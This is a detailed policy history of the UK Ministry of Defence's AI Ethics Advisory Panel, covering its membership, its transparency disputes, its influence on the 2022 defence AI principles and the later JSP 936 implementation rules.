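# The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel and Dstl's work on ethical AI

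## The panel's remit, members and rules on disclosure

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up the AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise it on the ethics of military artificial intelligence. The panel's members were senior officials and outside experts from universities, industry and civil society. They commented on the MOD's draft policies and told senior officials where they thought the drafts were wrong, but had no power to make decisions. Their best-known work concerns the five ethical principles for AI that the MOD published in June 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The panel met eleven times between March 2021 and December 2025, and in 2026 the MOD named an AI Expert Advisory Group as its successor.

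Several MOD bodies contributed to this work. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy team, drafted the principles and served as the panel's secretariat. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) helps the armed forces develop and adopt AI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MOD's research agency, and some of the research it commissions informs the DAU's policy work. These bodies overlap. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Steven Meers held posts in both Dstl and the DAIC when he briefed the panel on AI agents in February 2025.

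The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory unit on data and AI, helped the MOD consult more than 100 people and then create the panel. The centre explained in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that the panel was created because the MOD's policy needed outside scrutiny as it developed.

### Terms of reference

Under the Ministry of Defence's terms of reference, the panel was to advise on, scrutinise and challenge "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks" bearing on ethical AI in defence. It was to start with a set of ethical principles, a framework for implementing them, and governance to check that the results were ethical.

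The panel's powers were much narrower than its brief, as it had no decision-making authority and was not a formal board within the MOD. The Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was to convene and chair it, and would be personally accountable for the advice ministers received on AI ethics. The external members' views would therefore reach ministers through an MOD official. Membership was by invitation only. The MOD expected each member to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings and to comment on drafts in between, and it promised to send papers at least 48 hours ahead.

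The rules on disclosure caused most of the later trouble:

- The MOD would make the membership public.
- The DAU would keep minutes but not publish them, though anyone could ask for them under the Freedom of Information Act.
- Members had to declare conflicts of interest before taking part, and the MOD would publish the declarations. The Permanent Secretary would decide whether a conflict ruled someone out.
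- External members could talk publicly about military AI in general terms. They could not disclose the panel's discussions beyond what the MOD had already made public, or pass on its papers without permission.

These terms are undated. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that obtained a copy in 2023, listed them under 6 April 2020, while the Ministry of Defence's web page on the panel gives 2021 as the founding year. Both dates can be right if officials drafted the terms well in advance. The terms are written in the future tense, which supports this, and the Permanent Secretary told the panel's first meeting, on 1 March 2021, that it followed more than a year of consultation. But the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation dated its partnership with the MOD to about the end of 2020 and described the panel as a product of that work, so the 2020 date may be wrong.

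### Members

Ten external members attended that first meeting. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) minutes give their posts:

- Dapo Akande, director of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict
- Nick Colosimo, executive manager for future capabilities at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems
- Merel Ekelhof, foreign exchange officer at the US Department of Defense's Joint AI Center
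- Tabitha Goldstaub, founder of the company CognitionX and chair of the AI Council, which advised the government
- Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, chief executive of the company DIEM Analytics
- Peter Lee, professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth
- Richard Moyes, managing director and co-founder of Article 36, a non-profit that campaigns on the harm weapons cause
- Gopal Ramchurn, director of the Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub at the University of Southampton
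- Mariarosaria Taddeo, deputy director of the Digital Ethics Lab at the University of Oxford
- David Whetham, professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London

Five officials also sat on the panel: Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the Permanent Secretary, who chaired it; Dame Angela McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser; Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy; Kata Escott, Director of Strategy; and Lieutenant General Doug Chalmers, who ran military strategy and operations.

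By January 2024 the panel had gone from ten external members and five officials to nine and six. The Ministry of Defence (2024) membership list no longer includes Akande, who last attended in March 2021, but the other nine external members remained. The officials were all new. Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, now chaired the panel, and the others were Vernon Gibson, Alison Stevenson, Paul Wyatt and Lieutenant Generals Roly Walker and Tom Copinger-Symes. Copinger-Symes held a new seat for the deputy commander of Strategic Command, which housed many of the MOD's AI activities. The external membership changed little, and every external member who attended the last recorded meeting, in December 2025, had also attended the first.

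### In what sense independent

The government has called the panel "an independent expert panel". That is a fair description of the external members, who did not work for the MOD, and some of whom were blunt with it. In July 2022 one told officials that the UK's position on autonomous weapons was cautious and therefore not world-leading, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022). In April 2023 Peter Lee argued that any annual report should include dissenting voices, since a less uniform report would be more credible, and that members should not have to answer for the department's actions. The chair agreed, and described the panel's role as that of an "independent, critical friend" (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2023).

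It is much weaker as a description of the institution. The MOD picked the members and supplied the chair. The DAU wrote many of the drafts under review, circulated the papers and kept the minutes. Lincoln, who chaired from September 2023, introduced himself to a House of Lords committee that month as the official with "overall responsibility to Ministers" for implementing the defence AI strategy, so he was hearing the members' criticisms of a programme he was in charge of. In the same session, recorded in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a peer pressed the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, on whether the MOD applied special ethical principles to AI. Cartlidge replied that the MOD had an ethics panel and that its chairman was present.

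This arrangement had some merit. The panel had no powers, so it needed to be heard by someone who did, and a senior official who heard its objections in person could act on them quickly. But members had no route of their own to ministers, Parliament or the public.

Members also had professional ties to the bodies they were advising on or working alongside. Colosimo worked for a company that sells weapons to the MOD. Ekelhof worked inside the US Department of Defense, though later minutes note that she attended in a personal capacity. Dstl funded part of Taddeo's research. In 2024 a King's College London team under Whetham won a competitive Dstl contract to build an AI ethics training tool, and Whetham presented the tool to the panel that September, as the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) show. The rule on declarations was meant for ties like these, though none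 of them looks improper. People who understand military AI have often learned about it by working with militaries, and a panel without them would know less.

The MOD does not appear to have kept that rule. At the first meeting Chris Moore-Bick, the MOD's head of defence science and technology policy, told members to state any conflicts upfront. In July 2022 most members preferred to remain an informal "community of expertise" rather than take on a more formal role, partly to protect their independence. The minutes also give another reason, that with formal policy-making powers members "would have to declare an interest" in companies they were associated with. The terms of reference already required members to declare any conflict, which suggests that the rule was not in active use by then. In May 2024, more than three years after the first meeting, the DAU was still promising to contact members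 and compile their conflicts for publication, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). The minutes of the three later meetings do not mention the subject. The MOD's web page lists terms of reference, membership and minutes, but no declarations.

### Meetings

The right-hand column counts how many of the ten original external members attended.

| No. | Date | Chair | External members |
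|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 2021 | Sir Stephen Lovegrove, Permanent Secretary | 10 |
| 2 | 26 March 2021 | Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy (acting) | 8 |
| 3 | 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, Second Permanent Secretary | 8 |
| 4 | 5 July 2022 | Laurence Lee | 7 |
| 5 | 19 April 2023 | Damian Parmenter, a director general | 6 |
| 6 | 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, Second Permanent Secretary | 7 |
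| 7 | 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 5 |
| 8 | 24 May 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 5 |
| 9 | 26 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 7 |
| 10 | 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | 8 |
| 11 | 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, Chief Scientific Adviser | 6 |

(The file names of the ninth and eleventh sets of minutes are each a day later than the dates at the head of the documents. The table follows the documents.)

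Moore-Bick told the first meeting that the panel would meet often at the start and then settle into a quarterly cycle, but it never did. Only ten of the twenty quarters from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025 had a meeting. The terms of reference allowed this, since they set a maximum of one formal meeting a quarter and no minimum, but the MOD repeatedly missed its own dates. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for 26 March give 5 July 2021 as the date of the next meeting, which took place in October. The one after that was due early in 2022 and took place in July. The longest gaps, of nine months or more, came before the fourth, fifth and eleventh meetings.

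Lee and Taddeo attended all eleven meetings, and Goldstaub attended two. In December 2025 the members said that the MOD could give them more time to inform its policy by holding more frequent meetings. The chair asked the secretariat to draw up a forward plan. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), a reorganisation of the department had by then left it unclear who would chair the panel in future.

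### The dispute over disclosure

The panel was not public for its first fifteen months. The MOD had promised to name the members but had not set a date. In October 2021 members pressed for openness about their role in making policy and for their names to appear in the forthcoming policy paper. The DAU agreed, as the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) show. Officials expected to publish the paper that month, but it did not come out until June 2022, with the names in an annex.

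The panel's minutes were still not public on 27 April 2023, when Taddeo gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked how the MOD had chosen the panel's members, whether anyone had asked them about their interests, and whether the MOD funded any of the academics. He said he could find no trace of what the panel had advised or what difference its advice had made. The committee's chairman reminded the witnesses that parliamentary privilege protected them.

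In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she said she had played no part in selecting members. She acknowledged "a clear, but not secret, conflict of interest", because Dstl funded part of her research. She agreed that processes, notes and records could be more transparent, and said members raised this whenever they met. But she defended the mixed membership that bothered Browne. She argued that when legitimate interests conflict, all of them should be represented, provided there is a balance and the discussion is free, and she thought discussion on this panel was free. She also argued that without such a panel, a defence ministry would tend to reduce ethics to safety and security, or leave it to practitioners who lack the training to weigh one principle against another.

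Taddeo said the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback, often on wording, and that the MOD took this feedback "very seriously". She saw applying the principles as a separate job and wanted another board for it, "a panel with a stick" that could veto or review operations. When Browne asked whether an independent and transparent body should review how the MOD applied its principles, she said yes. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* rightly pointed out that this criticism came from someone close to the MOD, not a campaigner.

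That August, Drone Wars UK published the panel's terms of reference and the minutes of its first five meetings, which it had obtained through a freedom of information request. The release was consistent with the panel's terms, but the group objected to having to ask. It argued that senior officials were losing interest, because a director general had replaced the Permanent Secretary as chair and meetings had been delayed. It also said that staff still had no guidance on applying principles the panel had begun discussing thirty months earlier, and blamed the MOD rather than the panel. The criticism about timetables is justified. The criticism about the chair looks weaker in hindsight, because the Second Permanent Secretary chaired the next five meetings, although the Permanent Secretary never returned as chair, despite the terms of reference.

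On 15 September 2023, about a month after the disclosure, the MOD told the panel that it would publish minutes proactively and consider an annual transparency report. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for that day, it wanted to be more open as interest in the panel grew. Members had already been asking for this for two years, so outside pressure probably had a large influence on the decision. In November the MOD repeated the plan in a letter to the Lords committee.

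The House of Lords' *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* announced a committee's findings on 1 December 2023, after an inquiry with 35 witnesses and nearly 70 written submissions. The government had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case". It asked the MOD to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report, and to widen the panel's remit to cover autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in armed conflict. The committee's members were not natural opponents of the MOD, and Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) described them as drawn entirely from the core of the political and military establishment.

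In January 2024, panel members called the focus on transparency helpful and urged the Ministry of Defence to publish as much as it could, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024).

The government replied in February. In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) it accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the terms, the membership and the minutes. It also defended its record. Defence and security work limits outside engagement more than the work of other departments does, it argued, and few countries were as open about military AI or had set up a panel like this one. On the remit it gave no ground, because autonomous weapons already fell within "the full span" of policies in the terms of reference. On paper that is correct. In practice the MOD's own 2022 policy paper stated that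 the panel had not been involved in policy on lethal autonomous weapons, and Taddeo had told the Lords that the panel did not discuss them. (They do come up in the early minutes, mostly as news from the United Nations talks.)

The minutes of the panel's earlier meetings were online by its May 2024 meeting, and the MOD then published each new set. The terms of reference it posted beside them still contain the sentence ruling out publication. The early minutes are heavily redacted, especially those for April 2023, where even the title of the DAU's draft paper is blacked out, along with most of the members' views on it. The minutes from September 2023 onwards have no visible redactions. However, they no longer name the member behind most comments, as the minutes of the first, fourth and fifth meetings did, so readers may not learn who disagreed with whom. The minutes after January 2024 do not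 mention the annual transparency report.

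## How the panel's advice compares with the MOD's five published AI principles

DAU officials had a complete draft of the five principles before the panel first met, based on a long consultation they had run with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Any influence the panel had should therefore appear in the differences between that draft and the text in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

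### The draft officials brought to the panel

In 2018 a government review of national security capabilities identified the rapid growth of AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for defence. By 1 March 2021, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, officials had consulted more than 120 people from more than 80 organisations in defence, universities, industry and civil society. (The 2022 policy paper gives the lower figure of "over 100".)

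The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation helped with the consultation and ran workshops in which experts imagined possible futures for military AI and discussed how a government might respond to each. The centre concluded that an ethical framework would have to build on the laws of war and on existing military doctrine and lines of accountability. It also wanted the framework to cover a system's whole life, from procurement to use. The MOD and the centre also tested the principles on hypothetical military uses.

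The draft had five headings: humanity, accountability, explainability or understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The MOD has not published the draft, so most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from the comments people made on it. The DAU official who presented it on 1 March had a question about each heading:

- Was the humanity principle different enough from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought?
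- Did the wording on "context-specific" levels of human control dilute the accountability principle?
- Would "explainability" or "understanding" set the higher bar?
- Did the fourth principle dwell on harms specific to AI and neglect the wider harms of military action?
- Would reliability be better with some mention of safety or trust?

### Objections at the first meeting

The humanity principle drew the most criticism. Taddeo thought the heading risky because nobody could disagree with it and because it drew attention away from the many non-combat uses of AI. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam agreed that it was a problem, since it was unclear and overlapped with international humanitarian law. Ekelhof wanted it to avoid the language of that law but include military necessity, the idea that an action must serve a legitimate military purpose. McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, said the phrase "where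 reasonably possible" could cover many outcomes. But Akande, the panel's international lawyer, saw no harm in mixing legal and ethical language, provided the MOD did not end up with a lower standard than the law's.

Moyes asked for more detail about what the right level of understanding would look like in different uses. The Ministry of Defence blacked out the only other comment under that heading, which was by Colosimo. The readable parts of the minutes do not contain an answer to the DAU's question about which word set the higher standard.

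Bias and harm mitigation drew several objections. Moyes thought "harm" too narrow. Ramchurn thought the draft made too much of bias, because discriminatory results often come from badly managed data or training. Ekelhof complained that the principles read as burdens on defence and suggested the heading "equitable and safe" instead. Peter Lee advised against the term "function creep" because it might not mean much outside the MOD. Colosimo wanted officials to weigh the risk of failure against the need to automate, and to state what failure rates and consequences defence would accept. The only recorded comment on reliability came from Jaya-Ratnam, who wanted to leave out trust because it is hard to measure or demonstrate.

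Other advice concerned all five principles. Moyes wanted the MOD to make clear when it was talking about weapons and when it was talking about AI in general. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, who chaired the meeting, asked for a taxonomy showing where the principles affected systems with "kinetic effect", meaning physical force, and repeated the request when he closed the meeting. Ekelhof wanted the scope stated explicitly, with examples such as healthcare and logistics, so that public debate would not focus only on autonomous weapons. She also asked for a reference to the whole life of a system.

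The panel also briefly debated what counted as AI. Moore-Bick told Ramchurn that the MOD used NATO's definition, a system that does a task normally requiring human intelligence. Taddeo suggested building on it, because ethical problems start when a system learns beyond what its developers told it to do. The definition published in 2022 keeps the reference to human intelligence and adds "especially when the machines learn from data".

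### Two more meetings, and a long wait

The DAU brought a revised draft to the second meeting, on 26 March, with the first principle still called humanity. The Ministry of Defence's minutes list the points for discussion without names, so they don't show who held which view or whether members agreed. Members discussed whether to mention national as well as international law, and whether the references to military necessity, itself a legal concept, would bring back the confusion with international humanitarian law. They also considered whether to say more about the benefits of human control, whether the first principle left enough room to consider environmental damage, and whether the MOD might have an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI.

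The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation then presented a paper applying each principle to example uses. Members asked whether existing procurement rules would already catch the failures it described, and whether it focused too much on operations at the expense of design and commissioning. Dominic Wilson, the acting chair, added an item on how far the principles might restrict the armed forces. Members discussed systems that could work at different levels of autonomy in different settings, and separating "hard ethics", on which the law rests, from the "soft ethics" that shapes norms and everyday decisions.

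The drafting was nearly over by 7 October. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the DAU reported only "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments. The Second Permanent Secretary had already shared the principles with the heads of the armed forces. Officials agreed to review the forthcoming paper's content on lethal autonomous weapons. The change from "humanity" to "human-centricity" came after 26 March, so either the DAU counted it as minor or someone made it later. The panel did not meet again before publication in June 2022.

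### The five principles as published

The principles apply to every use of AI in defence, from "battlespace to back office", and throughout a system's life. The Ministry of Defence wrote in the preamble that the principles do not change or replace its legal duties.

Human-centricity requires teams to assess and consider a system's good and bad effects on humans, and to treat the people affected with respect, whether they are service personnel, civilians or people the armed forces attack. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* gives priority to human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". A team may conclude that using a system would be unethical because the harm outweighs the benefit, or that there is a strong ethical case for using it. But the headline sentence requires a team only to assess and consider the effects, so the team could do this thoroughly and still go ahead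 with something harmful.

Responsibility is more demanding because a team has to establish who is responsible for each part of a system and who owns each risk, from development to decommissioning, including when the system moves to a new setting. Outside suppliers can carry some of that responsibility. The duty holder, the person who formally answers for the system's risks, should accept responsibility only if satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved.

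Under the MOD's principle of understanding, users need training suited to their role. They may need to know what a system is for, when not to use it, and how it can fail. Developers must design systems that people can interpret. The MOD accepts that some machine-learning systems are too opaque to explain fully, but someone must then be able to audit the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it.

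Bias and harm mitigation means looking for unintended harm in advance. Developers should manage their datasets carefully, set safeguards and performance thresholds, and apply strict criteria before moving an existing system to a new context. The harms range from poor protection of personal data to military harm caused by unpredictable behaviour. The principle does not cover harms "already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", which presumably include civilian deaths that the law permits.

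The last principle, reliability, requires a system to do what it was designed for, within acceptable limits that people regularly review and test. It must also be secure against cyberattack. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a summary of the principles alongside the policy, and four of its five entries match the MOD's headline sentences exactly. The fifth requires systems to be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure", with regular monitoring, audit and evaluation. The MOD's version omits the word "safe" and the requirement for audit. The centre may have copied an earlier draft. If so, the MOD dropped safety from the headline late on, perhaps because it deals with safety under separate regulations.

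### Draft, advice and final text side by side

| Draft, March 2021 | Main advice | Published, June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Reduce the overlap with international humanitarian law; include military necessity; clarify "where reasonably possible" | Human-centricity | Followed on the first two points. Partly followed on the third: the phrase has gone, but effects need only be "as positive as possible" |
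| Accountability | Separate it from responsibility; give control its own principle; mention transparency | Responsibility | Followed on the first point, not followed on the second, partly followed on the third |
| Explainability or understanding | Describe the level needed for different uses | Understanding | Partly followed: the text lists kinds of knowledge but does not match them to uses |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Widen "harm"; put less weight on bias; rename it "equitable and safe" | Bias and harm mitigation | Partly followed on harm and bias; not followed on the name |
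| Reliability | Leave out trust; state acceptable thresholds for failure | Reliability | Followed on trust, which is not a requirement. Partly followed on thresholds: teams must set them, but the MOD gives none |

Some of the panel's general advice clearly appears in the final text. The preamble and several of the principles refer to the whole life of a system, as Ekelhof wanted. The principles also mention UK law beside international law, and environmental impacts under human-centricity. They reflect less of the advice from Moyes and Lovegrove. They contain no taxonomy and do not distinguish between a weapon and a payroll system, although the policy paper discusses weapons in a separate section and annex.

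### From accountability to responsibility

The second row shows that advice can change a lot between a meeting and a published policy. Suppose a program mislabels a building in a satellite image and a commander orders an attack based on the label. Roughly, responsibility concerns whose job it was to make sure the program was fit for that use, accountability concerns who has to answer for the result, and control concerns whether anyone could have caught the mistake or stopped the attack.

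The draft apparently treated responsibility and control as part of accountability. Taddeo said that responsibility and accountability were different and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Jaya-Ratnam pointed out that defence already distinguished clearly between the two. Moyes wanted to separate accountability from control. Ekelhof agreed that accountability and control should each have their own principle, but doubted whether control meant much outside weapons, because people delegate much of it to every other kind of tool. The Ministry of Defence's minutes also record an unattributed request to mention transparency as the means of tracing who was responsible.

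The published principle has the structure Taddeo described. It starts from the idea that humans, as "unique moral agents", must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI. The MOD then requires a clear account of how people control a system and the limits of that control. Control, responsibility and ownership of risk together "must enable clear accountability" for the outcome, so accountability now depends on responsibility.

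The Ministry of Defence did not give human control its own principle. Ekelhof's doubt suggests a reasonable explanation, since a principle about control would have little relevance to much back-office work. But without one, the published principles are firm about responsibility for a system and vague about how much control the people responsible must have. The DAU had itself asked whether the wording about context diluted the principle, but the Ministry kept the idea that how much control people have depends on the setting and on what each system can do. It added that the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes is essential, and that nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility.

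The MOD placed transparency under its principle of understanding, where it mainly concerns what the MOD tells the public, its suppliers and its allies. The auditing requirement under the same principle is closer to what the panel had discussed. Overall, the MOD seems to have partly followed the panel's advice.

### How much the matches prove

The MOD described the panel's role as "crucial" in 2022, and in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) it called the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles. King's College London credited Whetham with "vital insight" in *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). But he missed the meeting of 26 March, and none of the initialled comments from the first meeting is his, so his contribution must have come in written or unattributed comments, or outside the meetings.

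Where the published wording matches the panel's advice, officials may have taken the advice or may have been going to make the change anyway. The DAU's questions on 1 March show that officials had doubts about the overlap with international humanitarian law and the narrowness of "harm" before any panel member spoke. More than 100 other people had been commenting on the same ideas. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, commented on earlier drafts of the accompanying AI strategy and was pleased to find its recommendations reflected in the two documents. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also wanted the principles to harmonise with those of allies, who had their own wording.

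The separation of responsibility from accountability is better evidence of influence, because the DAU had not asked about it and Taddeo raised it directly. But Jaya-Ratnam's remark weakens this evidence, because if the distinction was an old one in defence, many officers could have suggested it.

The table probably makes the panel's advice look more successful than it was, because objections that had no effect may be in text that is not public. The MOD redacted ten whole comments and part of another from the minutes of the three 2021 meetings. Two of the ten come from the short discussion on 26 March about restricting the armed forces, the subject on which advice would have been most awkward to take. Only two other points from that discussion are legible. The members' written responses, which led to the last recorded changes, are not public either.

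The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", the policy paper's test for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, does not seem to have come out of the panel's meetings. In July 2022, after publication, members discussed the "subtle change of focus" to this wording, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes. The phrase is in the part of the policy that, by the MOD's own account, the panel had not worked on, and it attracted the sharpest criticism.

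### Criticism from outside, and the MOD's answer

Some of that criticism came from a member of the panel, Moyes (2022). *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* gave the first reaction of UK members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. They welcomed the government's acceptance that ethics as well as law should help decide where the limits lay. They also welcomed its decision to drop an old definition of autonomy so futuristic that it distracted from weapons close to production. But they argued that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything. The policy did not mention control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, or the need for people to understand what would trigger it to fire. It also left open whether a machine might automatically fire on people. Article 36 added that ministers had not consulted the public.

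The Lords committee also found "context-appropriate control" hard to define, and asked the government to explain how it would implement the five principles. The MOD replied in February 2024 that the phrase had to be flexible because military uses of AI differ so much. The appropriate level of control depends on a system's purpose, its surroundings, the threats it faces and the risks of its own behaviour. A high-speed air defence system, for instance, might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. The MOD defined human involvement as every point in a system's life at which qualified people use their judgement to direct or limit it. It agreed to spell out how it would apply the principles, and promised detailed internal rules. It refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, because campaigners and other states might use one as the starting point for a ban.

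This reply explains what "context" means but does not answer the main objection, because neither a commander nor Parliament can work out from a list of relevant factors how much control is too little. The MOD seems to want to leave that question open so that it can decide case by case.

Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) criticised the MOD's whole approach as "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". It suspected that the MOD had written its principles as a formality and would cite them whenever anyone challenged its use of AI. But after reading the panel's minutes, the group judged the members' comments on the draft constructive and mostly in line with its own views. It objected to Whetham's remark in July 2022 that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles", replying that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. The minute is a single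 line, and Whetham may only have meant that staff ignore rules they resent. The disagreement is still real, because Ekelhof had asked for principles that enabled the use of AI, and the MOD wrote a policy meant to "enable – rather than constrain". Such a policy will help a team that wants to behave well, but it gives critics little to hold the MOD to.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, accept that the MOD has set out its ethical principles in some detail, but argue that it has said remarkably little about what the law requires of military AI. JSP 936, the MOD's internal rules, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Companies now drive much of the development, and international humanitarian law does not oblige them to build products that comply with it. The MOD could therefore end up with a system that it must either redesign at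 great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the MOD to treat legal and ethical questions as distinct, work out its own legal position and tell industry early. In 2021 Moyes and Ekelhof wanted to keep legal language out of the humanity principle, which was reasonable advice about an ethical text but depended on the MOD explaining the law elsewhere. On Sari and Evans's account, it has yet to do so.

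## Putting the principles into practice, and the panel's replacement, 2023 to 2026

MOD staff still had no detailed rules for applying the five principles when the panel met in April 2023, ten months after the MOD published them. Moore-Bick presented a draft policy on implementation and told members it described an "idealised end state", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023). The MOD has blacked out the draft's title and most of the discussion, but the draft was probably an early version of JSP 936, the department's internal rules on "Dependable AI in Defence".

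A few of the members' comments are legible. Jaya-Ratnam thought the armed forces already had good processes for introducing new technology safely, but pointed out that people can still use a safe system unethically. Jaya-Ratnam asked whether requirements for assurance, which means gathering and checking evidence that a system is safe and does what its makers claim, were missing here. It was a good question, because tests of how often a program misidentifies a vehicle don't show what a commander will use the program for. Moyes saw no clear direction yet and thought concrete case studies would help. Taddeo, presenting research that Dstl had commissioned, said more generally that ethical principles for AI are too abstract for people to apply easily without guidance.

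The MOD published JSP 936 in November 2024, 29 months after the principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024) for January shows that officials had planned to issue the rules internally first and release them publicly later, partly so that companies would know what the MOD required.

### From a principle to a duty

JSP 936 adds to the published principles. For example, the principle of responsibility requires a team to settle who is responsible for what, but doesn't specify who will notice if the team fails to do so. JSP 936 addresses this by creating a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each part of the MOD, who answers for how staff there apply the principles.

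If an army unit wants to use an image-labelling program that another part of the MOD developed for making maps, the principle already requires it to work out who owns the risks in the new setting. With a Responsible AI Senior Officer in place, a senior person is also accountable if the unit skips this step, so compliance no longer depends only on the project team's good intentions.

In January 2024 the MOD was calling these people "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officers". It planned to bring them together as a group and to write guidance for them on skills, ethical risk assessments and testing throughout a system's life. (In the final title, "responsible" describes the AI and not the officer.)

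The arrangement is weak because each officer belongs to the organisation whose projects he or she answers for. Taddeo, who had asked in the Lords for a panel "with a stick", described in a paper how a more powerful ethics board might work. The board would set thresholds for how fully a system must meet each ethical requirement, depending on the risk of the particular use. A program for scheduling repairs might pass with some requirements only partly met, while a program for finding targets might not. Moore-Bick told the panel in January 2024 that the paper set out "a useful vision" and that officials were considering what to learn from it. Members agreed that the milder options put to them that day would be useful: a transparency report, more case studies, and a chance to advise on the DAIC's work.

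Thirteen months after JSP 936 came out, members were still asking the MOD to explain what it meant by "Responsible AI" and "AI assurance". They also wanted it to publish case studies showing who, besides senior officers, makes decisions about AI, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes for December 2025. The rules had evidently not made either point clear even to outsiders who had been advising on them for years.

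### The projects that members saw

The panel got its case studies in September 2023. Officials from the DAU and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had run workshops with three project teams to find out how they were applying the principles. One team worked on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Another was using AI and automation to improve command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces. The third was exploring whether AI could predict where service personnel would be redeployed. All three said they were using AI to help people make better decisions, not replace them.

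The centre found that existing MOD processes already covered some of the principles well, while others needed specific attention. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023), the centre recommended more guidance on when in a project to consider ethics, and common tools such as model and dataset cards, which are short, standard descriptions of the purpose and limitations of a model or dataset. It also wanted the MOD to build the principles into its dealings with suppliers.

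Members liked the workshops and thought that discussion could guard against "ethics washing" and help create the right culture, which checklists alone might not do. Their most practical advice was that someone must keep managing a system's risks when it passes from its developers to its operators, and that ethical assurance must extend to the companies that build it. They also warned that people might misuse a system or refuse to use it, and that enemies might corrupt its data. They added that teams might need help when principles conflict or must be weighed against military necessity.

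This was useful advice on process, but the panel had limited evidence. Members heard officials' findings from workshops in which the teams described their own work, so the finding that all three took ethical risks "very seriously" depends heavily on what the teams chose to say.

The minutes also list staff from EC2 Spearhead, an army project, as attending, but do not attribute any question or comment to them or record any advice to the project by name. "C2" is the usual military abbreviation for command and control, so the project may have been the second of the three case studies.

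In January 2024 Peter Lee presented ATRACT, a project from outside the MOD. It was a three-year, publicly funded project at four universities to develop a drone system that would help front-line medics decide whom to treat in the first ten minutes after an injury. Its researchers regularly filled in a detailed ethics checklist and wrote statements on the issues it raised. Members asked how medics under pressure could avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They also discussed how the drones would cope with contested airspace and lost communications, and how international humanitarian law applies to the order in which medics treat the wounded. The DAU committed to turning the project into a case study.

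The minutes for April 2023, September 2023, January 2024 and December 2025 do not show the panel reviewing a particular weapon, although the April 2023 minutes are too heavily redacted to rule it out. The members discussed the use of force in general terms. In January 2024 they noted that "further work" was needed to understand what context-appropriate, meaningful human control looks like for systems with different degrees of autonomy.

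### The meeting of December 2025

The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, called for much greater use of AI to prepare the armed forces for war. At the panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, Moore-Bick told members that the MOD was considering updating its 2022 approach, given the review, the speed of technical change and the arrival of ChatGPT five months after the original policy. Officials wanted to reaffirm the ethical principles while being ambitious about adopting AI. They suggested resilience and clearer governance as possible new themes.

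Members advised the MOD to consider its appetite for risk and to focus on the ethical risks of *not* using AI, while still considering problems such as automation bias. Their reasoning was presumably that if software would spot civilians whom a tired analyst would miss, a commander who refuses to use it may be responsible for avoidable deaths. The panel had touched on the same idea in 2021.

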